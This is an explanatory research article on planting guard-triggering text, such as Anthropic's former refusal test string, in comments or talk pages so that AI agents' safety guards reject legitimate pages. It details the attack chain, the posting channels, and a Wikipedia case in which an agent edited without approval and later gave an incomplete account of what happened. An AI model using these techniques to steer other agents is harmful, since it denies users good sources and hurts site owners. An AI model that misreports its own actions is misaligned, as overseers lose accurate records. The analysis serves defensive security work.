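# Planting guard-triggering text in legitimate sources so that AI agents reject them

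## What a guard does and how a harmless source gets rejected

An AI agent is a language model that reads sources and uses tools to carry out a task for a user. A source can be an entire web page, code repository, document or product listing. Some people write text meant to hijack agents, so developers often add a guard, which is a separate classifier or model that checks what an agent reads or does and returns a verdict. Guards make mistakes, and an outsider can deliberately cause one by adding text to a reputable page so that the guard rejects the page and the agent uses a different source.

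Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find a library for reading spreadsheet files. The agent searches and opens the page of a well-maintained, well-documented library. A stranger has left a comment below the documentation that is worded like an attack on AI models. The guard detects the comment and blocks the whole page, so the agent never receives the documentation. The agent then opens the next search result, a lesser-known library, and recommends that one. Nobody changed the first library's code, and the developer sees only the recommendation. Researchers have studied most parts of this hypothetical case separately.

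### Where a guard sits and what it returns

Microsoft's overview of guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points where a guard can intervene: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. A planted comment arrives with the tool's response, because fetching a web page is a tool call. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers a question from documents fetched by a search step, a guard can likewise screen the documents before the model reads them. Other guards check only the agent's proposed actions. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses "guardrail" in this narrower sense, for a model that classifies each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe before it runs.

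Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes guards at two of these points in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, classifiers stand in for the user who would otherwise approve each command. A probe scans file contents, fetched web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something resembles a hijacking attempt, the probe adds a warning but still passes the material to the agent. A second classifier evaluates risky actions before they run and can block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results. A comment on a web page can therefore trigger the probe, but it can't directly reach the classifier that can block actions. Anyone who wanted this agent to abandon a page would depend on how the agent responds to the probe's warning.

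Operators can often choose whether a guard warns or blocks. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a commercial guard that screens third-party documents and web pages for hidden instructions, can be set to "annotate" or "block". Its response includes one value for whether it detected an attack and another for whether it filtered the content. The same comment on the same page can therefore get a source rejected in one deployment and only add a log entry in another.

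Some newer guards can return a third verdict, which sends the agent back to revise its plan. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a guard that passes a tool call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. The agent gets up to two retries before the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. The guard wrongly blocked two of the 429 test scenarios that the agent had handled correctly without it. However, it checks for missing arguments, skipped tools and redundant calls, and the test did not include deliberate attempts to make it block good work.

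Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, argue for the third verdict because guards that can only allow or block tend to treat a whole task as unsafe when one part of it is, so the harmless part is lost too. Their own guard answers "proceed", "refuse" or "update", and an "update" comes with written advice on which part of the plan to drop. They compared it with an earlier guard whose ratings end in a yes-or-no verdict, placing both in the same framework and hiding hostile instructions in tool responses. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent, attacks succeeded at similar rates, 4.24% under the yes-or-no guard and 6.05% under the three-way guard, but the agent finished the user's legitimate task in only 0.59% of cases under the first, compared with 61.59% under the second. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the gap in task completion was much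 narrower (52.28% against 72.75%). The two guards also differ in their training, so the extra verdict may not explain the whole gap.

### False positives and false negatives

A guard's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Lowering one usually raises the other. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reasons about the actions the first has flagged, lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%. Anthropic measured the 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls but the 17% on only 52 real cases of overreach, so the 17% represents about nine missed actions.

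Training a guard to catch more attacks can also make it reject more harmless pages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports on a small detector retrained on the study's own pop-up attacks. These attacks had compromised the two test agents in 91.5% and 87.0% of cases, but never succeeded after the retraining. On pages with legitimate notices in place of the hostile pop-ups, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and to 76.7% for the other.

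Strong general models show the same trade-off when they serve as guards. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on yes-or-no verdicts for whole web pages, half of which contained an attack. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and flagged 14 to 15% of the clean pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5%, but the accuracy figures imply that it missed about one attack in five on the HTML pages, where Astra missed about one in thirty. The clean pages are probably harder to classify than ordinary web pages, because most of them are pages where an earlier detector had flagged a real attack, which was then removed.

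That earlier detector provides rare data on a guard in daily use. It belongs to a deployed browser agent and combines a classifier with 25 text patterns. Over about a year the classifier flagged some 603,000 pages, and Chen and colleagues added a sample of pages that matched the patterns. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages. Three models then voted twice on each page, and 58,036 pages got the four votes out of six that the researchers required to count a page as a real attempt to redirect an agent. Even if all 58,036 came from the classifier's flags, roughly nine in ten of the pages it flagged failed that test. The test is strict, and flagging a page does not by itself mean rejecting it, but a guard in production evidently flags a great many pages that contain no working attack.

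### Three things that can do the rejecting

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) study attacks that deliberately cause false positives, whereas most security research had looked for ways past a guard. They distinguish between rule-based filters, guard models and the language model's own safety training. All three can cause an agent to lose a source, but the kind of evidence differs among them.

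A rule fires when the text contains a fixed pattern. The clearest example is a reserved string, which a vendor has set aside to make a model stop. One test can show whether a text triggers such a rule, and the result holds until somebody changes the rule. Looser rules that match security vocabulary also fire on harmless text. *SkillGate* (2026), a study of scanners for the instruction files that coding agents load, found that one such scanner would block about half of all harmless files.

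A guard model's verdict is an estimate that depends on the wording of a passage, the text around it and even the file format. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano flagged 48% of clean pages when they were in HTML and 29% of the same pages in Markdown. Many guard models also flag harmless text that sounds like an instruction, a weakness known as over-defence. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that 5.7% of legitimate retrievals were wrongly flagged, and most of these contained instruction-like text such as technical documentation. Tests of a guard model therefore produce a rate that holds only for that model on the collection of pages tested.

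An agent can also refuse without a guard, because its developer trained it to avoid dangerous material. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25 to 30% of the pages in the same benchmark. Many of those pages were clean. If a refusal counts as a flag, the model's false-positive rate on HTML pages rises from 6.5% to 23.6%. However, a refusal in a classification test is weak evidence of how a model behaves as an agent. Chen and colleagues also ran fifteen models as agents, and in 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had called the page an attack when asked separately. Measuring how often agents would give up a source therefore requires testing them while they use it.

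### Right about the passage, wrong about the source

In the library example, the guard was right to flag the comment, because a stranger wrote it to interfere with AI models. The error was rejecting the whole page because of the comment, which gives no evidence about whether the library works. A source-level false positive is the rejection of a legitimate source, even when the guard correctly flagged a passage in it.

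Many guards take that step by design. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WebSentinel*, split a page into segments such as comments, forms and pop-ups, and check each one against the rest of the page. The page counts as contaminated if at least one segment does. Write *g*(*s*) = 1 for a flagged segment and 0 for a clean one, and the verdict on a page with *n* segments is

*G* = max(*g*(*s*₁), …, *g*(*s*ₙ)).

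A single segment from an outsider makes *G* = 1, however much sound material the owner has published around it. The rule also makes accidental false alarms more common. The clean discussion pages that Wang and colleagues collected had about 16 comments each. If a guard wrongly flagged one comment in a hundred, independently of the others, it would wrongly flag about 15% of such pages. Their system records which segment caused the alarm, so an agent or site owner can remove it and keep the rest. They can't do this with a guard that returns only one verdict for the whole page.

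Treating a page as a single unit also ignores that it can have several authors. On a forum or a software repository, strangers may have written most of the text. *Prismata* (2026), a defence for web agents, separates the site's own text from what users and outside parties have added.

Standard error rates do not measure this problem. On *BrowseSafe++*, a guard is supposed to flag any page with a planted attack, so flagging the library's page would count as a success. A guard with a perfect score there would reject every page on which an outsider had left a recognisable attack. None of the false-positive rates above includes such cases, so a guard could reduce them all to zero and remain fully open to this kind of manipulation.

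There is still a serious case for rejecting the page, because hostile text that reaches an agent can do harm. Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its text after each failure, up to 64 attempts per task. It succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and on 95% against the open model Kimi K2. An operator whose agent can send email or move money may reasonably prefer to lose a good page. The argument is weaker for an agent that only reads and compares, and weaker again if the guard can remove the passage and keep the page. The argument also depends on the agent's next source being no worse.

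### Text that only has to be noticed

Prompt injection is text in what a model reads that tries to give it instructions. In the version that Sun and colleagues study, the attacker appends an instruction to a tool's response and wins if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Here the attacker wins earlier and needs no obedience. Zhang and colleagues write the safeguard as a function *f* that returns 1 for unsafe content and 0 otherwise. Carried over to a legitimate source *x* and a planted trigger *t*, meaning text that an outsider adds so that a guard or a safety-trained model reacts to it, the attack succeeds against the guard when

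*f*(*x*) = 0 and *f*(*x* + *t*) = 1.

In their own experiments the attacker tampered with the user's request or with the model's training, which takes more access than posting a comment.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions defeats prompt injection, but it does not stop an attacker who wants the source rejected, because the guard reacts before the agent decides anything. A clumsy injection that no current model would obey may make an excellent trigger because it is easy to recognise. Better detection can even help the attacker if the agent loses the whole source whenever the guard detects an injection.

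### The links of the chain

For the stranger's comment to move the developer from one library to another, five things have to happen in order.

1. The outsider posts the text on the page, and it survives moderation, spam filters and later edits.
2. The agent fetches the page, and the part with the planted text is in what it fetches.
3. The guard, or the agent's own safety training, reacts to the text.
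4. The system drops the whole source, where it might have removed the passage or attached a warning.
5. The agent chooses something else, ideally something that the attacker prefers.

No published study appears to have measured all five links together. If each link held half the time, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 3% of the time. If each held 90% of the time, the chain would hold 59% of the time. A high success rate at the third link, where most measurements have been made, is therefore weak evidence of how often the whole attack succeeds. A low overall rate may still be enough for an attacker, because comments are easy to post and many agents may read the same page. An attacker who only wants a rival's page to go unread doesn't need the last link to hold.

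The fifth link has received the least attention as a risk, partly because designers consider it a strength. Anthropic writes that after a wrongly blocked action, Claude Code "usually finds an alternative path", which is the right behaviour for ordinary errors. But Anthropic is describing blocked actions, where the agent still has the user's goal to guide it. An agent that has lost a source must choose a replacement from the other search results, and the attacker may have planted one of them.

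## What an outsider can write on someone else's page

Outsiders can often add text to somebody else's page easily, because many reputable pages invite comments, reviews or edits. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) assume roughly this much access in *Mind the Web*, their study of agents that operate a browser. Their attacker can post comments, reviews and forum messages, place advertisements or alter shared documents, but can't touch the agent's code, observe its reasoning or change the user's request.

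A single post can affect a commercial agent. *Agent Data Injection*, a short report by Choi from a security laboratory at Seoul National University, describes one fake product review that made three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, click buttons their users had never intended. The review was meant to steer the agents, not to trip a guard, but it shows that a stranger's review can reach agents people use.

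### The channels

The table shows the usual permissions on large public platforms. Owners can tighten most of them, for example by closing comments or restricting who may open an issue.

| Channel | Who can post | How much | Where it appears | Who can remove it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and forum replies | Usually anyone with an account | Several paragraphs | Below the article or opening post, in an order set by date or votes | Site staff, volunteer moderators and automated filters; anything from seconds to never |
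| Product and business reviews | Anyone with an account; some shops require a purchase | A few paragraphs | On the product page or a separate page of reviews | The platform; a seller can usually only report a review or reply to it |
| Repository issues | Anyone with an account, if the project is public and accepts issues | Several pages | On the issue's own page, outside the code and documentation | The project's maintainers, once they notice it |
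| Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) | Usually the same people | Several pages, plus the proposed changes | On the request's own page; in the project's files only if a maintainer accepts it | Maintainers can close a request at once, but a closed request usually stays readable |
| Wiki articles | On Wikipedia almost anyone, except on protected pages | Whole sections | In the article, wherever the editor puts it | Any other editor, often within minutes on Wikipedia |
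| Wiki talk pages | Almost anyone | Several paragraphs | On a discussion page beside the article | Any other editor, though custom favours leaving other people's comments alone |
| Shared documents | People with comment or edit rights, sometimes anyone with the link | Any amount with edit rights | In the margin or in the text itself | The owner and other editors, when they next open the document |
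| Free-text metadata, such as display names, captions and tags | Whoever owns the account or uploads the file | A few words to a few sentences | Beside the post, in search results or only in the page's code | The platform or the uploader, often only after a complaint |

Limits on length offer little protection. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that about 13 added words were often enough to get an invented product or service into a report by an agent that runs many searches. Placement matters more than length. A coding agent that reads only a project's documentation never sees its issues, but an agent fixing a bug may read little besides the issues. Talk pages likewise matter only to agents that open them. A reserved test string has already appeared on a talk page, as the next section describes.

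Most of these channels let an outsider add text but not change the owner's. The platform decides where the new text goes, and other people can push it down the page or delete it. A wiki is the main exception, because an editor there can also choose where to put the text and rewrite what surrounds it. But every other editor can do the same, and the page history shows who changed what.

Outsiders also have trouble hiding what they post, since many platforms strip the styling that could make text invisible. The text has to trigger a guard, but moderators and ordinary readers have to overlook it or leave it alone.

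### Hostile text that users have already posted

Researchers have found few prompt injections in users' posts so far. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After excluding tutorials and news articles that only quote such phrases, the researchers counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

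Site operators wrote 80.6% of these injections, many of them to disrupt AI crawlers or to forbid reuse of their content. Another 17.6% came from people who publish whole entries on a platform, such as job advertisements. Comments and other user interactions accounted for only 220 injections, or 1.8%. But these injections appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or 28%. Their share is larger by site because an operator can repeat one text across thousands of pages, while a commenter has to post on each page separately.

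These counts are lower bounds because the search could find only known phrasings, it may have missed other languages, and Common Crawl contains little from behind logins. The study sorts injections into six categories by apparent purpose, and none covers attempts to make a guard reject someone else's page. Such an attempt could look like any other injection, so the study can't show how common these attempts are.

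Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with different injections, each prepared in four formats. Their results add up to 5,200 runs, in which the models followed the planted instruction 81 times (1.6%) and explicitly pointed out an injection 838 times (16%). Models therefore noticed the injections about ten times as often as they obeyed them, and text planted to trigger a guard only has to be noticed. The researchers did not measure whether a model that spotted an injection then distrusted the rest of the page.

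### How long the text stays

The most detailed removal times come from Wikipedia and are now several years old. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) examined whether a malicious edit could last long enough to enter the copies of Wikipedia that developers use to train models. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They collected all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by phrases that editors commonly use when undoing an edit. They counted the time between each reversion and the previous edit as the lifetime of the removed text.

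About half of the reverted edits lasted less than five minutes, and about 65% lasted less than half an hour. Editors had removed about 90% within a day. These figures exclude edits that nobody reverted. The method also underestimates how long offending text lasted if it was added before the most recent edit.

Some false text has lasted far longer. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor on the Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of invented articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. Those articles looked like ordinary history, but a planted trigger that resembles an attack would probably be removed sooner from a well-watched page.

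Planted text that is soon removed can still reach agents if they visit the page often enough. If agents fetch a page ten times an hour, text that stays up for five minutes is fetched less than once on average, while text that stays up for a day is fetched about 240 times. An attacker can also repost the text after each removal.

Deleting text from the live page does not delete it from copies. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when the copying process would reach most articles. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have placed text in 6.5% of the articles in an English copy, if Wikipedia did nothing to stop a flood of edits. Rates for other languages ran up to 25.3%. An agent that searches such a copy may therefore read a passage that editors removed long ago. But search engines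 take time to register changes, so an agent that depends on a search index may never see a comment that moderators delete within minutes.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older versions of their affected pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a version from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. This figure probably overstates how long injections last, because the sample included only text still online in October 2025 and so missed most short-lived posts. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections placed in ordinary page elements were gone. Both figures combine users' posts with text by site operators, who have no reason to remove their own text.

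There is less evidence about moderation on other sites. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long posts would survive on Reddit or similar sites. But after news outlets covered an early draft of their study, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already posting text to influence AI answers and changed their moderation practices.

### From the page to the agent

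Text that stays on a page can still fail to reach the agent, because agents rarely receive a page in full. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that read a page's underlying structure, which can miss words inside an image, from agents that work from screenshots, which see only what the browser displays. Many systems combine the two methods, which gives an attacker more ways to reach the agent.

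Other systems reduce a page to plain text, which keeps the words of a comment but discards the markup that identifies them as a comment. In the summarising tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed planted instructions in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on full HTML. The researchers attribute the difference to the lost markup, which often showed that the site had hidden the instruction. A guard that receives plain text may also fail to distinguish a stranger's comment from the owner's writing. However, about a fifth of the full-HTML runs failed because many pages were too long for the model.

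Agents often read only the search result for a page. Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so the three open-source research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested normally saw only the snippet of about 25 words that the search engine returned for each thread. The search engine chooses the snippet's text, which may not include a planted comment.

When an agent receives a whole page, it usually shortens it. STORM joins the fetched pages and cuts the text off at 4,000 words. Co-STORM, a related agent, allows 1,000 words in each turn of its internal discussion. OmniThink splits pages into chunks of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match the section it is writing. A word limit can cut off a comment at the end of a long thread, and OmniThink's selection would probably discard a trigger unrelated to the topic.

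However, these steps help only if they happen before the guard screens the page. Otherwise, a comment that the agent would never have read can trigger the guard, and the user loses the whole page.

Some interfaces omit free text. If a shopping agent requests only a product's price, stock level and average rating, it receives three numbers and no review text. A hostile review could still lower the average rating, but it could not trigger the guard.

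### How often agents read user-written pages

Zhang and colleagues gave STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink 176 questions on 11 topics and counted how many of the retrieved URLs belonged to eight platforms for user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. The share was 16.7% for Co-STORM, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink, and more than half of those URLs came from Reddit in each case. The share is probably lower for questions in general, because the researchers chose topics where people value community advice and manipulation could be profitable, such as choosing antivirus software and cancelling a subscription.

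An attacker benefits most from a page that comes up again and again. For an agent *A*, a page *u* and a group *Q* of related questions, Zhang and colleagues define the page's recurrence as

*ρ*(*u*) = (number of questions in *Q* for which *A* retrieves *u*) / (number of questions in *Q*).

A value of 1 means the agent retrieves the page for every question in the group. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 product-comparison questions. For each of the three agents, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. Weight-loss supplements had almost no such pages, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results.

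The researchers then simulated an attack by adding about 13 words to the search snippet of the most frequently retrieved user-written page on each topic. They did this by intercepting the agents' search results, so nothing false appeared on the live web. The added text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and the final report named the promoted product or service in 22% to 37%. For a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements, the text reached the agent in only 21.5% of runs.

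The figures for reaching the agent are relevant to planted triggers, because a trigger would have to reach the agent the same way. They are optimistic, because they assume the post is still online and the search engine includes it in the snippet. The figures for the final report are less relevant, because that attacker wanted the agent to read and believe the page.

Commercial systems differ widely in how much user-written text they cite. On the same 176 questions, user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) found a similar gap in 3,861 answers about American and Japanese political parties, collected in May 2026. The study sorted the cited sites by how hard they are to publish on. Sites that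 are easy to publish on supplied at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations, compared with 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's for the American parties and 17.2% for the Japanese ones.

The low-barrier group includes websites that anyone can set up, so its size overstates how many cited pages let a stranger add text to someone else's work. The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may search differently.

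Citations are an imperfect measure of exposure because an agent can read a page without citing it. Citation counts also miss the pages where a planted trigger worked, because an agent can't cite a page that a guard rejects before the agent reads it.

### What citations tell an attacker

Citations let users check an answer, but they also show outsiders which sites a system relies on. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows nothing about the search component or the users' questions. The attacker reads the citations, picks out the sites where anyone can upload, and publishes false documents there.

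The researchers ran a small test of this on ChatGPT and Perplexity, with five questions for each subject. Some subjects were people the researchers had invented, so the only documents about them were the researchers' own, and false documents turned up in 99% of answers. Other subjects were rare animal species that already had genuine pages. For the species, false documents turned up in 20% of ChatGPT's answers and 40% of Perplexity's, and accuracy fell from 100% to 85% on both systems.

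Citations are even more useful to an attacker who plants a trigger, because they can identify the exact page as well as the site. If the page later disappears from the answers, the attacker has a hint that the trigger worked, though a change in the search results could also remove it.

### Adding a passage and adding a document

Most studies of attacks on RAG systems give the attacker a whole document. If *D* is the collection that the system searches and *d* is the attacker's document, the attack changes

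*D* to *D* ∪ {*d*}.

When a stranger comments on an existing page, the comment *t* changes the page *x* into *x* + *t*. The collection gains no new document, and its other documents stay the same.

A new document has to compete for a place in the search results, as the rare-species test shows, while an established page already has one. But the attacker controls every word of a new document and only a small part of an existing page. When Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, the addition typically made up 0.5% to 3.9% of all the text the agents retrieved. Even so, the agent named the promoted item in its report in 30% to 53% of the runs where it received the altered thread.

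Many RAG studies also give the attacker knowledge that an outsider would lack. Choi and colleagues compared nine earlier attacks, and each required access to the users' questions, the search component or the document collection. Success rates from such studies are therefore a poor guide to what someone who can only post comments can do.

If the guard rejects *x* + *t*, the user loses the legitimate page *x* along with the attacker's text, whereas rejecting *d* removes only the attacker's document.

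## Reserved test strings that make a model stop

The simplest trigger is a string that a vendor publishes so that developers can set off a safety mechanism on purpose. Antivirus software has long had such a string in the EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. The file contains a short line of harmless text that scanners treat as a virus, so a technician can save it to disk and check whether the scanner raises an alarm without handling real malware.

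EICAR's specification limits the alarm to very short files that begin with the string, so a long document that quotes it should pass. Signatures of real malware can lack such a limit. In 2017 Wressnegger and colleagues described "anti-virus assisted attacks", in which someone plants a malware signature in a harmless file so that the owner's own scanner deletes it. A guard can make the same mistake by correctly flagging a comment but rejecting the legitimate page that contains it.

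### Anthropic's test string

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic runs classifiers that can cut off an answer while the model is still producing it. The developer's software then receives a stop signal labelled "refusal" and any text already produced. Software that isn't prepared for this may show the user a partial answer or nothing. Developers need to test for this, preferably without writing a prompt that breaks Anthropic's rules. An older version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a string that always produced a refusal when sent as the prompt.

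The string also worked when it reached Claude in other ways. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that anyone who could get it into a retrieved document, a tool's output or a shared chat could stop Claude from responding. He considered this a risk in how developers combine untrusted text with prompts rather than a vulnerability in Claude itself. But each developer could only filter the string out in their own software, while Anthropic could change what the string did for everyone.

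A page of Anthropic's own documentation was apparently an early example of a legitimate source that Claude could not read, even though no attacker had altered it. The security researcher Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported that linking to the page and asking Claude what it was could stop the model.

### Why one exposure could stop a whole session

A language model does not retain earlier requests, so the software around it resends the record of the conversation with each new message. If a web page containing the string enters that record, the model receives the string again every time.

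Just as one flagged comment can get a whole page rejected, one message or tool result containing the string in the conversation history makes every later request fail, even if the user has changed the subject. Anthropic warned developers about this and told them to remove or update the refused turn before continuing. Frichette adds that if software stores and replays old conversations, one such entry can cause an outage that lasts until an operator intervenes.

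An agent that runs on a schedule can also pick up the string again the next time it visits the page. Its operator has to remove the string from the stored record and keep it out of new fetches, because the agent can read it from either one.

Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated review in which a model reads a submitted document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before any check begins. The record can look like a normal completion, so the operator may not notice the problem at first. A submitter can therefore use the string to avoid inspection.

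### Site owners who wanted Claude to stay away

The blogger cerement (2026) wrote in *of agents and refusals* on 13 February that the string had circulated a couple of days earlier, and suggested that owners add it to their own code repositories.

Another blogger, Aphyr, added it to every page of his site because he was receiving so much spam written by language models. When he asked Claude about one of his pages, the chat paused with a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. His test was first-hand but informal. He also found that the effect depended on how the page presented the string, and that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one. He expected to wait a few days for the copies to update. A site owner who removed a string planted by someone else would face the same delay.

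Aphyr was deciding who could read his own writing. Any loss of readers fell on him, and the only other people harmed were Claude users who opened his pages and had their chats stopped. An outsider who posts the string under somebody else's article makes that decision for the owner, who loses readers without knowing why. Claude would have responded the same way in both cases, because nothing in the text identified who had put it there.

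### The Wikipedia talk page

The best-documented case of other people using the string against an agent comes from Wikipedia, where almost anyone can write on a talk page. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the account soon confirmed that it was an agent built with Claude. An editor then used the refusal string, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

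The agent, clawtom, gave its own account in a blog post, *The Refusal String Attack*. It wrote that a scheduled program fetched its talk page and that the session died every time. The logs showed usage policy violations and no ordinary errors, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Its operator first removed the Wikipedia task, but sessions kept dying. After twelve hours of debugging, they found the string. The operator then changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the stored context from earlier runs. That the first repair failed fits the mechanism described above, because the old context would have kept stopping the model even after the agent no longer visited the page.

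Within a week, the editor who had blocked the account asked what its purpose had been, and the agent answered at length. Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The Wikipedian reports that an editor searched the public history of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

In another post, *The Interrogation*, dated 12 March, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote that an editor had posted the string twice and that it "doesn't affect my responses", which is hard to reconcile with that account. The claim may have been true after the repair, but the post omits the dead sessions that the agent describes in the other account. It also places both attempts after the block, while The Wikipedian places the first one before it.

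The agent's posts are first-hand but unverified. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent wrote them itself, and a language model can produce a plausible account of debugging that never happened. *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, adds that the operator confirmed running the agent and said he might have suggested that it write about the episode. A human wrote The Wikipedian's account from the public talk pages, which he says Claude helped him analyse. Those pages can show that the agent stopped replying after the first attempt, but not why. The agent is the only source for the policy violations in the logs. Still, the string probably did stop the agent the first time, since its code had changed before the second attempt and it kept replying after that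 one.

Even if every detail is accurate, the case covers only the first three steps: someone other than the agent's operator posted text, the agent fetched it, and the model reacted. The editors were enforcing Wikipedia's rules against an unapproved bot and had no rival page to promote. The whole session stopped, so the agent did not reject the talk page and turn to another source. A stopped agent can't recommend anything, so this outcome is of little use to someone who wants it to recommend a different product.

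### Scrubbing the string

Some agent developers had prepared for the problem before the Wikipedia incident. On 21 January 2026, Peter Steinberger added a filter to Clawdbot, the open-source personal assistant later known as OpenClaw. A coding-session log on Traces reproduces the change. Before a prompt goes to an Anthropic model, the filter replaces the string with a similar phrase, labelled "redacted", that no longer matches. According to a comment in the code, this is to avoid "poisoning" session transcripts.

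The filter cleaned only the incoming prompt. An AI assistant that examined the code in the same Traces log concluded that the filter left earlier history unchanged. Text the agent fetched later in the same run would apparently have bypassed the filter too. Steinberger also added a test, but it used the opening part of the string with a random ending. When the user in the log sent the opening part alone, the assistant answered normally. If Anthropic's rule required the full string, the test would have passed even without the filter.

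The agent from the Wikipedia case proposed a filter at a later point, where fetched pages and search results enter the model's context. It submitted the filter on 13 March to NanoClaw, the open-source software on which it ran, in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026). According to the description, the filter had caught the string on Wikipedia. A reviewer found that the submitted version did nothing, because it returned the cleaned text under field names that the surrounding software did not recognise, so the model would still have received the original. The agent corrected the names the next day. If the operator's own repair did work on Wikipedia, it must have differed from the code the agent first submitted.

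The reviewer also objected that a filter for one exact string would miss slightly altered versions. This matters less for a reserved string than for most triggers, because an altered version would probably fail to stop the model too, but it would matter a great deal for a guard model, which can react to many different wordings. An exact filter also protects only against strings its developer knows about. Anthropic documented a second test string for a different feature, but Frichette found in limited testing that it did not work reliably.

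clawtom describes another defence, which is to fetch pages in a separate process from the one that does the reasoning. If the string stops the first process, the second never sees the page and can carry on. This protects the session but not the source. The agent continues without the page and may use another, which is the result that a planted trigger needs. Scrubbing avoids this by removing the string and keeping the rest of the page.

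### The patch and what remains

Frichette now marks his page as deprecated. He writes in a notice there that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026 and that the string no longer triggers the refusal. Anthropic's later documentation is consistent with this. *Streaming refusals*, which has code samples for Claude Opus 4.7, and the newer edition of *Handle streaming refusals*, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, no longer mention the test string. Removing the string from the documentation would not disable it, though, so the evidence for the patch itself is Frichette's notice.

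Patching the string does not change what happens after a genuine refusal. Anthropic still tells developers to reset the conversation, and now also recommends retrying the request on another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a system that monitors only errors will miss it. This matches the agent's account of sessions that ended without an error.

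If a developer has enabled Anthropic's newer fallback feature and a classifier declines a request, the system can resend it to a different, possibly less capable Claude model instead of stopping the session. Later requests in that conversation can go straight to the replacement for about an hour. Anthropic recommends no replacement for some kinds of refusal, and by default those refusals stand. A page that triggered a classifier could therefore still affect the rest of the conversation, although Anthropic describes the feature for declined requests in general and reports no test with text planted by outsiders.

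Without a reserved string, an outsider would have to write text that a classifier judges dangerous. The text need not be harmful, since Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger its classifiers. But Olejnik notes that these refusals depend on policy and context, which makes them less predictable than the response to a reserved string.

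## How a planted passage makes a guard model flag a whole page

A guard model learns from examples to estimate how likely a text is to be an attack, so an outsider without a reserved string must write something that resembles the attacks in those examples. An obvious prompt injection often does, but moderators can recognise and delete it. Text that has the same effect on the guard but looks harmless to people is therefore more useful to an attacker. Many guard models react to harmless-looking text because certain words strongly affect their estimates, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

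### Why certain words weigh so much

Developers train a guard model on a collection of attacks and a collection of harmless texts. Some words appear in many of the attacks and in hardly any of the harmless texts, "ignore" being the standard example. If *w* means that such a word appears in a text, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the text is an attack:

odds(attack | *w*) = odds(attack) × *P*(*w* | attack) / *P*(*w* | harmless).

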